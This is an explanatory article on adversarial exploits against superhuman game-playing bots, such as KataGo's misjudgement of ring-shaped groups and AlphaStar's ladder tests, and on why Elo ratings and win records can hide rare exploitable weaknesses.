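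Wu thinks the network may have learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of four to its western neighbour. This works for a group shaped like a tree, because each branch has an end and its liberties are counted once. In a ring, the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. If the count moved one point per layer, it would go around a ring of 20 stones twice in 40 layers, so five real liberties could appear to be ten.

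A contributor to the same discussion compared this to a common programming mistake, in which a program exploring a network of connected points doesn't keep track of which ones it has visited. Such a program is simpler and works on networks without loops, but it goes around any loop repeatedly. This simpler method would give the right answer in almost every Go game, so training would do little to replace it.

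The explainer's author doubted that this fully explained the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, which is evidence that the ring itself causes the error. He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared, and it made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside. In other tests, he checked KataGo's prediction of who would own each point at the end of the game. Adding a liberty or filling an eye didn't produce the large error, but adding the connection that closed a ring did.

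These edits are good evidence that rings trigger the misjudgement, but weaker evidence for double counting, since any other rule that fails on rings would produce the same results. KataGo also already receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, which Wu added after bots had overlooked simple captures of very large groups. This complicates his idea but doesn't refute it, because judging whether a group will survive takes more than counting its present liberties. Wu says he is more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, but writes that it is "not proven".

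Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They took positions that contained a ring and changed one or two stones to break it. In one pair, based on a real game, changing the colour of a single stone altered the score by at most a point. It did not change which groups lived or died, how many liberties each group had, or the best next move. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

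The researchers compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Up to layer 25, the two positions produced fairly similar activations. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point, differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a version that Wu had retrained on positions with rings. The difference between positions was smaller when the ring was alive, and it disappeared when the ring was already broken and changing the stone did not affect it.

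This suggests that these channels respond to rings and are somehow connected with the misjudgement. The misjudgement may begin in earlier layers, since the original and retrained networks already start to differ there, most sharply from around layer 21. The researchers thought altering the channels might make KataGo more robust, but they didn't try it. Their measurements don't show whether the network counts any liberties twice.

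Wu attributes the weakness both to the rarity of rings and to the way convolutional networks pass information. The second factor looks less important because Tseng and colleagues later found the same weakness in a Go program that used a transformer, a different kind of network. They think self-play is the more likely cause, although they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

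### Why more search doesn't rescue the bot

The adversary, which used only 600 visits itself, won most of its games against KataGo even when KataGo ran at very high search settings. A program that searched far enough ahead would find the capture of the ring in time to avoid it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096, defended version | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, ordinary version | 1,000 | 97.3% |
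| 1 million, ordinary version | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, ordinary version | 50 | 72% |

The defended version follows an extra rule that stops it from passing too early, a weakness that an earlier adversary had exploited. The test at 10 million visits had only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% to 72% might be chance, but the larger drop from 97.3% is not. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel at the highest setting, which tends to make it slightly weaker than the same number of visits on one thread.

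Search is of limited help because the same network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, a move that rescues the ring will seem to gain nothing, and the search may give it few visits. The search may also give few visits to the moves that lead to the capture, because KataGo would be unlikely to play them. The search's estimate becomes reliable only once it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate the ring correctly.

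If a program examined ten possible moves at every turn, it would have to check 1,000 sequences to look three moves ahead and 100 million to look eight ahead. KataGo's search is far more selective, but a distant capture is still much harder for it to find.

The win rates could have fallen even if extra search doesn't help KataGo judge rings. The adversary chose its moves as if KataGo didn't search at all, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo's visits increase. A bot that searches more might also happen to build fewer rings. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on single positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits. Pelrine picked the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the team gave it more visits to find a winning move.

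The researchers began with ten positions from games against an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. They later tested six in which the decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture.

| Visits | Winning move found, first ten positions | Winning move found, six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
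| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the last of the six short traps at 2.5 million visits. More search clearly improved its judgement in many of these positions, often at settings practical on good hardware. The samples are small because a strong player had to analyse every position by hand.

The fully trained adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. The team compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits with 25 at the lower setting. The decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture at 10 million visits, and never fewer than five, compared with an average of 6.4 at the lower setting. The adversary had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and had probably learned to choose positions in which the danger was more moves away.

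The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came only from lost games, they don't show how often KataGo would fail at a billion visits in general. On high-end consumer hardware, a billion visits would take more than four days per move.

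## What a ladder rating calculates, and how it averages an exploit away

A ladder rating combines a bot's results against everyone it meets, so an exploit has little effect on the rating if few opponents use it. KataGo, running at a setting far above human strength, lost 97% of its games to the adversary, but on a ladder it would meet very few opponents who play that way.

### How Elo turns results into a number

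Many ladders use the Elo system, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess, or a close relative of it. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score of a game between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400)).

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. After the game, each player's rating moves according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

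new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

The constant K limits how much one game can change a rating. Suppose K is 32 and a bot rated 1,500 plays a person rated 1,300. The bot's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and the person loses the same amount. If it loses, it drops 24.3 points, to 1,475.7. A bot that wins 76% of such games makes about three small gains for every large loss, so its rating stays roughly the same.

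Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if every player meets every other equally often, ratings settle when each player's total score matches the total that the ratings predict, even if the scores against individual opponents don't match. A bot that does slightly worse against everyone can therefore have the same rating as one that beats nearly everyone and loses badly to a few.

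K also determines how long a result affects the rating. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), an Elo rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games. That is about 40 games when K is 10 and 10 games when K is 40.

### How matchmaking chooses the opponents

Straka and colleagues put their bot on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players move armies across a map they can only partly see. A matchmaking program assigned its opponents. Over two months, the bot won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. Its games against humans break down as follows, in the site's rating units.

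| Opponent's rating | Games | Bot's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| All humans | 1,069 | 82.0% |

The overall figure depends on how many games the bot played in each band. With the same number of games in every band, it would have been 80.5%. Rating systems correct for this by giving more credit for beating stronger players, but they don't adjust for the strategy an opponent uses. If a few people had used an exploit, their wins would be mixed in with the bot's other losses in this table.

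The site uses OpenSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The displayed rating is the skill estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so it tends to rise as a player plays more games. This margin accounts for the uncertainty of having few results, but it can't account for strategies that no opponent has tried.

A simple average of a player's results against all the others assumes that each opponent is equally likely, as *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out. On a ladder, matchmaking determines how often a player meets each opponent. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that when all pairings are equally likely, Elo eventually ranks players by their average win rate. When matchmaking is uneven, Elo can rank a weaker player above a stronger one, even if the stronger player does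 at least as well against every possible opponent.

### An invented example of dilution

Suppose a bot wins 99% of ordinary games but only 5% of games in which its opponent uses a certain exploit. All its opponents have the same rating, and one game in 1,000 involves the exploit. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any bot:

overall win rate = 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.98906, or 98.906%.

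Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating lead that a win rate p implies:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The exploit reduces the bot's lead over its opponents from about 798 points to about 782. A single defeat at K = 32 would lower its rating by nearly 32 points, twice the exploit's long-run effect. In 10,000 games, the bot would lose about 100 ordinary games and 9 or 10 to the exploit, and each loss would count the same.

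| Share of games with the exploit | Overall win rate | Implied rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 798 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.906% | 782 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.06% | 681 |
| 1 in 10 | 89.6% | 374 |
| All | 5% | −512 |

The bot is equally exploitable in every row, but its implied lead varies by 1,310 points because its opponents behave differently. A bot with no exploitable weakness that won 98.906% of its games whatever its opponents did would have the same rating as the bot in the second row.

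### Why one number cannot represent a cycle

Elo can predict that A usually beats B and B usually beats C only by rating A above B and B above C. It must then also predict that A usually beats C, even if C usually wins. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even game between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

The Go adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of 623 rating points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo leads the best human by over 600 points. Adding the two leads would place the adversary more than 1,200 points above any person, but it settled around 17 kyu in public play and lost to a novice.

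The public games were slightly unfair to the adversary, because it planned its moves as if each person would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

One of those versions came from early in KataGo's training and was weaker than the one the adversary had learned to beat. The research team looked at games from partway through the adversary's training, when it was starting to beat later versions but losing more often to this early one. They suspect that the early version won more often because it played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners often do, and some of those moves happened to save the group under attack. They suspect it was no better at seeing the trap.

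### Splitting results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of the results that a single rating per player can explain from the part that it can't. They convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even game and about 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning. A player's rating is its average log-odds against the whole field. The differences between these ratings make up the *transitive* part of the results, and the rest is the *cyclic* part.

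Elo can predict every game correctly only if the cyclic part is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this requires the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A to add up to zero for any three players. The adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats a novice, and the novice usually beats the adversary, so all three log-odds are positive and can't add up to zero.

Their extension of Elo gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, as well as the rating r. It predicts the log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 as

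r₁ − r₂ + a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

In rock-paper-scissors, all the ratings can be 0. If rock has (a, b) = (1, 0), paper (0, −1) and scissors (−1, 1), the formula gives log-odds of 1 for paper beating rock, scissors beating paper and rock beating scissors. Log-odds of 1 correspond to a 73% chance of winning, and larger values of a and b would bring this closer to 100%.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Two of the AlphaGo versions, one using its value network and the other its policy network, formed a cycle with Zen.

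| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Extended version's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Fitting two extra numbers for each program should improve predictions somewhat, but the cycle between these Go programs was real, and it appeared years before anyone trained the adversary.

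Elo ratings also depend on how many similar players take part. In another of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. Adding a copy of C gives B another opponent it beats and A another it loses to. Elo ratings fitted to a full round of games then put B about 180 points above A and predict that B will beat A 74% of the time, although it does so only 1% of the time. Similarly, when most people on a ladder play in the same ordinary way, a bot's results against them can outweigh its losses to one person with an exploit.

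Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which weights opponents by their share of a mixture of players that no player can beat on average, so adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings. If the only players were KataGo, the adversary and the novice, all three would tie. The tie would reflect KataGo's weakness, but it would be a poor guide to who plays better Go. Neither Nash averaging nor the extended Elo could have revealed that weakness without data from the adversary or someone using its strategy.

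### Newer ratings and their need for data

Several papers address the same limits. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a player rated 1,300 who consistently beats one rated 1,500 because of their playing styles, and adds a table of such counter relationships to the usual ratings. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) presents a method that learns categories of players that counter one another, and updates both the categories and the ratings after each game. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a rating method whose results don't change when someone adds copies of a player.

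More detailed ratings don't always predict better. Tang and colleagues tested the model behind Elo, which gives each player a single number, on eight sets of results, including Go and StarCraft, and rejected it for all eight. This doesn't prove that cycles were common, because changes in players' skill could also make the model fail, and most pairs of players had never met. The researchers then compared how well different systems predicted each game from earlier ones. They scored each system by its average −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

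| Data | Average games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 22,000 players | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Go, 426,000 players | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| Hearthstone, 27 types of card deck | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 |

TrueSkill, like Elo, gives each player a single skill estimate, but it also tracks how uncertain that estimate is. One of these two simpler systems gave the best predictions for StarCraft and Go, while the extended Elo did best for Hearthstone, which had far more games per competitor. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A system with more numbers to learn needs more games before those numbers become useful, and a rare exploit on a large ladder provides very few.

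Straka and colleagues still relied on a single rating per player in 2026. They recalculated Elo and OpenSkill ratings from all 173,776 ranked games played on the ladder during their test, and their bot came first under every setting. This is good evidence that it was the strongest player on that ladder on average, but none of those ratings could represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

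### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that cycles matter less at high levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrow at the upper end, where results depend mostly on skill.

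"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part of the top exists by constructing a cycle of strategies in Go. Each player fills their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that decides who should win, and the loser resigns. The table can make the second strategy beat the first, the third beat the second, and so on, until the first beats the last. Half a board can encode about 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play Go this way, and these strategies are weak against ordinary opponents.

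The evidence for the narrow upper end comes from experiments. For several simple games, including Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They found a mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, removed the programs in it, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups they removed were largest at medium strength and smaller near the top. They found a similar pattern among 900 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, but warned that this pattern reflected how AlphaStar was trained rather than StarCraft II itself.

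Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect mostly transitive results from a program as strong as KataGo, and present their adversary as evidence against that expectation. The conflict is clearest in a simplified version of the theory, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo, the adversary and the novice form a cycle, so all three would have to be in the same layer.

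Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't divide so neatly. Their broader claim is about whole groups of strategies, so a weak member of one group can still beat a strong member of another. Cycles can therefore become rarer among strong players even if a weak player can reliably beat one of them. Their experiments would probably have missed such a case, because they used tiny boards and general search programs, none of which had trained to beat a particular opponent.

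The two results are compatible if the claim is about populations of strong players. But the adversary undermines the inference that a particular program's strength makes it safe from weak opponents. Perfect play would be safe, but KataGo is far from perfect even though it is superhuman. Czarnecki and colleagues had already mentioned the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, and argued that cycles could affect learning programs much more than human players.

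## What ladder opponents try and what they leave untried

An exploit can lower a bot's rating only once someone on the ladder finds and uses it. Players are more likely to do so if they know they are facing a bot, can play the same version again and can study recordings of its games. It also helps if they gain something by exploiting the bot and tell one another what works. Most ladders meet only some of these conditions.

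### What helps players find an exploit

Players who know their opponent is a bot have a reason to try strange things. A person may never repeat an odd mistake, but a program that doesn't learn between games will often make the same one in the same situation. A player who notices the mistake can plan the next game around it.

A plan for beating a bot is useful only if the player faces the same version again. One win could be luck, and a player usually needs several games to work out which part of a strategy mattered. If the developer replaces the bot in the meantime, the player may have to start again.

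Replays, or recordings of complete games, show what the bot was doing while the player was looking elsewhere. Players who pool their replays can spot a habit of the bot's that none of them would have noticed alone. Once one player has found a way to win by exploiting that habit, the others can copy it.

Ladders do worst at rewarding the search. Suppose a player normally wins 20% of games against a bot and thinks of a trick that has a 1% chance of being a real exploit. If it is one, it wins 95% of the time, and otherwise it always loses. The player's chance of winning with the untested trick is therefore 0.95%. With the Elo constant K at 32, trying it once has an expected cost of

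32 × (0.20 − 0.0095) = 6.1 rating points.

If the trick works, the player at first gains an average of 32 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 24 points from each later game with it, and less as their rating rises. But the trick has only a 1% chance of working, so the player would need to expect at least 25 more games against this bot to make the attempt worthwhile. Someone who meets the bot once or twice by chance does better to play normally. At OpenAI's 2017 event, where the goal was to beat the Dota bot, people found three ways to do it.

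### How MaNa beat AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in all five games they played. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement the following month, placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

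However, MaNa played a different agent in each of the five games. DeepMind picked them from a large group that it had trained against one another, so a habit he noticed in one game might have been absent from the next.

On 24 January 2019 MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar. He loaded some units into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar brought its army back to defend, he picked up his units and left, then returned once the army had moved away. AlphaStar responded the same way each time. While its army went back and forth, MaNa built a stronger one, and he won.

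Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, describes this as a blatant failure to manage units sensibly. He also discusses whether a change to the program explains it. The earlier agents had received data on every visible unit on the map, but the new one had to move a camera, as a human player does, and saw only about one screen at a time. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December.

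Korzekwa suspects the camera and the short training mattered most. The new agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, perhaps because it couldn't look at two places at once. As for training time, an earlier set of agents with about seven days of training lost 94% of their games against the December agents.

DeepMind's own figures make both explanations less convincing. After seven days of training, a camera version had an estimated rating of over 7,000 on the company's internal leaderboard, almost as high as the version without a camera and well above the estimate for MaNa. DeepMind had trained it against agents that were already strong, so seven days may have been enough to catch up. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues later found that the camera reduced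 performance, but they tested this on agents that had only learned to imitate people.

The internal ratings came from games between programs. If none of those programs harassed its opponent as MaNa did, a weakness to harassment wouldn't have affected the ratings. Korzekwa therefore couldn't rule out that AlphaStar had been easy to exploit all along and that MaNa needed six games to find out how. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any of the training agents had used similar tactics.

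MaNa won by provoking the same bad response several times in one game, which looks more like a specific error than general weakness. A weaker agent would lose more often, but for various reasons. The error isn't a proven exploit, because he won only once with it. He could have tried the same harassment on the December agents, but no such rematch appears in DeepMind's published accounts.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

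In July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, invited players in Europe to help test AlphaStar on the ordinary ladder. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, players who opted in might meet the bot through normal matchmaking, and the result would count towards their rating. The bot would play anonymously and would not learn from these games. Vinyals and colleagues report that most players opted in.

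The team tested AlphaStar at three stages of its training.

| Version | Training | Games with each race | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | Above 84% |
| Mid | 27 days of games between agents | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days of games between agents | 30 | Above 99.8% |

The final version won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all at the level of Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region.

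Blizzard said AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted to measure its performance in games where "players use their usual mix of strategies". A player who knew they were facing AlphaStar might have tried to trick it, and the result wouldn't have shown how well it did in a normal ladder game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

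The way they calculated the final ratings also assumed that opponents wouldn't adapt. They looked for the rating that best fitted all the results, using Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((AlphaStar's rating − opponent's rating) / 568).

Here Φ converts the rating difference into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, a lead of 568 points gives an 84% chance of winning. The calculation treats games as independent, so an opponent has the same chance in the tenth game as in the first if the ratings haven't changed. An opponent who had learned how to beat the bot would break that assumption, but the test made such learning very difficult.

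A player who beat AlphaStar couldn't ask for a rematch to see whether the same plan would work again. Players didn't know which of their opponents was AlphaStar, and Blizzard wouldn't reveal when or how often it played. Even a player who guessed correctly might have met a different version next time. DeepMind published the replays with its results in October, after the test was over.

### Players who recognised the bot

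Some people identified AlphaStar anyway. Scientific American reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, these accounts did things that would be extremely difficult for a person. The players identified AlphaStar after 50 games of the middle test, and the team then stopped the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them.

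Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, became suspicious of his opponent near the end of a match he went on to win. When it had clearly lost, the opponent lifted its buildings off the ground and flew workers into his base to attack his units. The replay showed that it had never used control groups, which let a player select a chosen set of units with one key. Korzekwa knew of no strong human player who plays without them. Other players then published dozens of replays of opponents who didn't use them either.

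These replays also contained mistakes that skilled people almost never make. The suspected bots blocked themselves into their own bases with buildings, crowded their armies into dangerous narrow passages, and kept using strategies that weren't working. Korzekwa thought the mistakes resembled the one that made AlphaStar lose the game against MaNa. He relied on players' guesses about which accounts belonged to the bot, though the missing control groups make many of those guesses believable.

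The players had found a way to recognise the bot and were collecting its errors, which are first steps towards finding an exploit. It isn't clear that anyone recognised it early enough in a game to use this knowledge. DeepMind wanted to measure the bot's ordinary strength, so the discovery spoiled the test, and the account switching made another discovery less likely.

Even people who admired AlphaStar doubted that its weaknesses were gone. Dave Churchill, a researcher who has worked on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that he thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. *AlphaStar* (2019), another DeepMind post, announced the Grandmaster result in October and quoted MaNa as saying that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He had no chance in the ladder games to show whether he could win by exploiting them.

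### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

The Generals.io bot built by Straka and colleagues faced the same people far more often. It won 82.5% of its rated games and topped every weekly standing in a test that ran from 8 April to 8 June 2026. The team used one fixed version of the bot on two accounts throughout. Ranked games on the site last about three minutes on average, so a determined player can make many attempts.

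Twenty-one people played the bot at least ten times each, accounting for 736 of its 1,069 games against humans. The table shows the four who played it most often and the one with the best record against it of the 21.

| Opponent | Games | Bot's wins and losses | Bot's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 249 | 184–65 | 73.9% |
| Kongbai | 130 | 112–18 | 86.2% |
| shimatetsu | 42 | 25–17 | 59.5% |
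| hkjkgh | 42 | 37–5 | 88.1% |
| KyIe VaIentine | 21 | 12–9 | 57.1% |

The two humans who reached the highest ratings during the test were Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and shimatetsu. Both played the same version of the bot again afterwards. Including those later games, the bot's record is 189–67 against Mithraaaa and 32–18 against shimatetsu.

None of the 21 regular opponents won more games than they lost. If one of them had found a method that nearly always worked and kept using it, that player would probably have a winning record. Their record is better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's ladder test because the regular opponents had time to notice the bot's habits.

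The totals can't show whether anyone was getting better at beating the bot. Mithraaaa's 65 wins during the test might have been spread evenly over two months or bunched at the end. In the few later games, the bot won five of seven against Mithraaaa and seven of eight against shimatetsu, so there is no sign that either had learned how to beat it. Straka and colleagues don't report a trend over time, but they released the replays and dates of all the rated games, so others could look for one.

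They also don't report whether opponents knew they were playing a bot. The regulars may well have guessed, since one of the accounts was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like a list of training settings. The other was called Average Joe, an account that earlier versions of the bot had used before the test. A player who had found a weakness in one of those versions could have met a different version under the same name.

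The researchers fitted a curve to the bot's results against humans, and it suggests that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half their games against the bot. The highest rating anyone else had in the weekly standings was 107.9. But the curve describes how ordinary opponents do as they get stronger, and a player with an exploit might not need to be stronger.

Straka and colleagues don't report trying to exploit the bot or train a best response to it, though there was good reason to try. Two of them had built an earlier bot, zero v3, which received extra rewards during each game. They found that self-play without those rewards led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new bot trained without extra rewards and only against its current self. It beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games, so longer training may have removed the problem. A ladder record is weak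 evidence of that unless some opponents knew how to exploit too much aggression.

The new bot plays with an average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which might make it more robust. The team expected averaging to preserve good responses to opponents that the bot no longer met in self-play. When they tested the averaged network against the latest unaveraged one, it was stronger for most of the training, by 65 Elo points on average. This shows that averaging helped against a closely related network, but not that the bot could handle an unfamiliar strategy.

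### The evidence from Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. A program called DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an internet platform for the game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had played against DeepNash and wasn't surprised by its ranking. De Boer also co-wrote the paper. He had an advantage over ordinary ladder opponents because he knew what he was playing, but he comments only on DeepNash's strength and doesn't mention any search for a repeatable way to beat it.

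Sokota and colleagues presented a newer Stratego program in 2025. Straka and colleagues describe it as superhuman but don't discuss who played against it or under what conditions. They do trace its training method to an earlier study that Sokota also worked on, which measured exploitability in standard benchmark games. In that study, fairly simple self-play methods did at least as well as more specialised ones when carefully tuned. Sokota's team then extended the approach to Stratego, a much larger game.

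Exploitability differs from a ladder record because it depends on the best possible opponent, so a low value in a benchmark game covers strategies that nobody on a ladder would think of. But a method can work well in a small game and still leave errors in a large one. In Go, for example, self-play should in theory have removed KataGo's weakness, but it didn't. The benchmark results are also less relevant to the Generals.io bot, because Straka and colleagues left out a part of the Stratego method that stops the network from changing too much at each step.

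### KataGo's years of public use

KataGo has been public since 2019. As far as the discoverers of the cyclic attack know, nobody had used it to beat KataGo before they did, even though KataGo's opponents had much better opportunities to find a weakness than AlphaStar's did, because anyone could download the program, play the same version as often as they liked, take back moves and see its estimate of every position.

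Most people had other uses for KataGo. Go players often run it to find mistakes in their own games, and they treat its estimates as correct. Those estimates make the cyclic attack look hopeless, because they show KataGo winning until shortly before it loses the ring. A player who thought of the attack and checked it with KataGo would probably have given up on it, because the analysis would contain the same error that the attack exploits.

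People were also unlikely to discover the attack by accident, because large rings are rare in normal games and surrounding one takes a long time. A ladder player who seemed to be losing badly would often resign and start another game.

People who used Go programs had already noticed part of the problem, which was that the programs misjudged rings of stones. But a strange estimate in one game is easy to treat as a curiosity, and turning it into an attack takes someone willing to lose many games while trying.

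Years of public play are good evidence that a bot has no exploit that works within a few moves or comes up often in normal games. Somebody would probably have found such an exploit in KataGo by 2022. The same record is much weaker evidence against a plan that looks lost until just before it succeeds. Other players copied the cyclic attack soon after it became public, so many people had already been good enough to carry it out but had no reason to try it.

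## How much robustness a win rate supports

We can use a bot's win record to put a likely upper limit on how often it will lose to more opponents of the same kind, but not on how often it would lose to someone who knows its weakness.

### What an unbeaten run rules out

If a bot loses each game with probability p, whatever happened in the other games, the chance that it wins n games in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on its loss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

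(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. After 300 operations without complications, a surgeon can put the risk below 1%, but can't call it zero.

Before the OpenAI Five Arena opened, Irpan recalled that AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program, had gone 60–0 against professionals. Sixty straight wins put the upper limit on its loss rate at 5%, so Master could still lose as many as one in 20 such games. OpenAI Five won its first 458 Arena games, which put its upper limit at 0.66%. Over the whole Arena, it lost 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58%, which is within that limit.

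### Why the limit doesn't cover a chosen opponent

Suppose a share q of games contains an exploit, and the bot loses those games with probability r and wins all the others. Its overall loss rate is q × r. After 1,000 straight wins, the upper limit on q × r is 0.3%. That record is consistent with an exploit that hardly ever works, and also with one that always works but appears in at most three games in 1,000. If an attacker uses the exploit in every game, q is 1 and the bot loses at rate r. The 1,000 wins don't narrow r, which could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

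Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured a gap of this kind in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. Each test began from a random pose, and a typical version fell once in 110,000 tests. They then trained a second network to predict which poses were dangerous, using data from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. For each new test, they drew a batch of random poses and used the one with the highest predicted risk. They typically needed 33 tests to find a fall, so choosing the pose this way made falls about 3,000 times more frequent.

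The dangerous poses came from the same distribution as the random ones, so random testing could have found them eventually. But a 95% chance of seeing even one fall would have required over 300,000 tests, more than the humanoid's entire training. When the team compared 50 versions by random testing, 36 never fell, so the team could not use the results to choose among those 36. An opponent in a game controls much more than the starting position, so a bot's results against average opponents and against opponents chosen to beat it could differ even more.

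### How the Arena's losses cluster

The Arena's loss rate depends on how one treats the 3,140 games that human players abandoned.

| Games counted | Bot's losses | Loss rate | 95% interval, if games were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,257 | 42 | 0.58% | 0.42% to 0.78% |
| The 4,117 that people finished | 42 | 1.02% | 0.74% to 1.38% |

Games that people abandoned because they were losing are real wins for the bot, but games they left before play began provide no evidence of how well it plays. The most sensible estimate of OpenAI Five's loss rate is therefore between 0.58% and 1.02%. GamesBeat reported 4,075 wins for the bot, a count that excludes abandoned games, alongside a 99.4% win rate that includes them.

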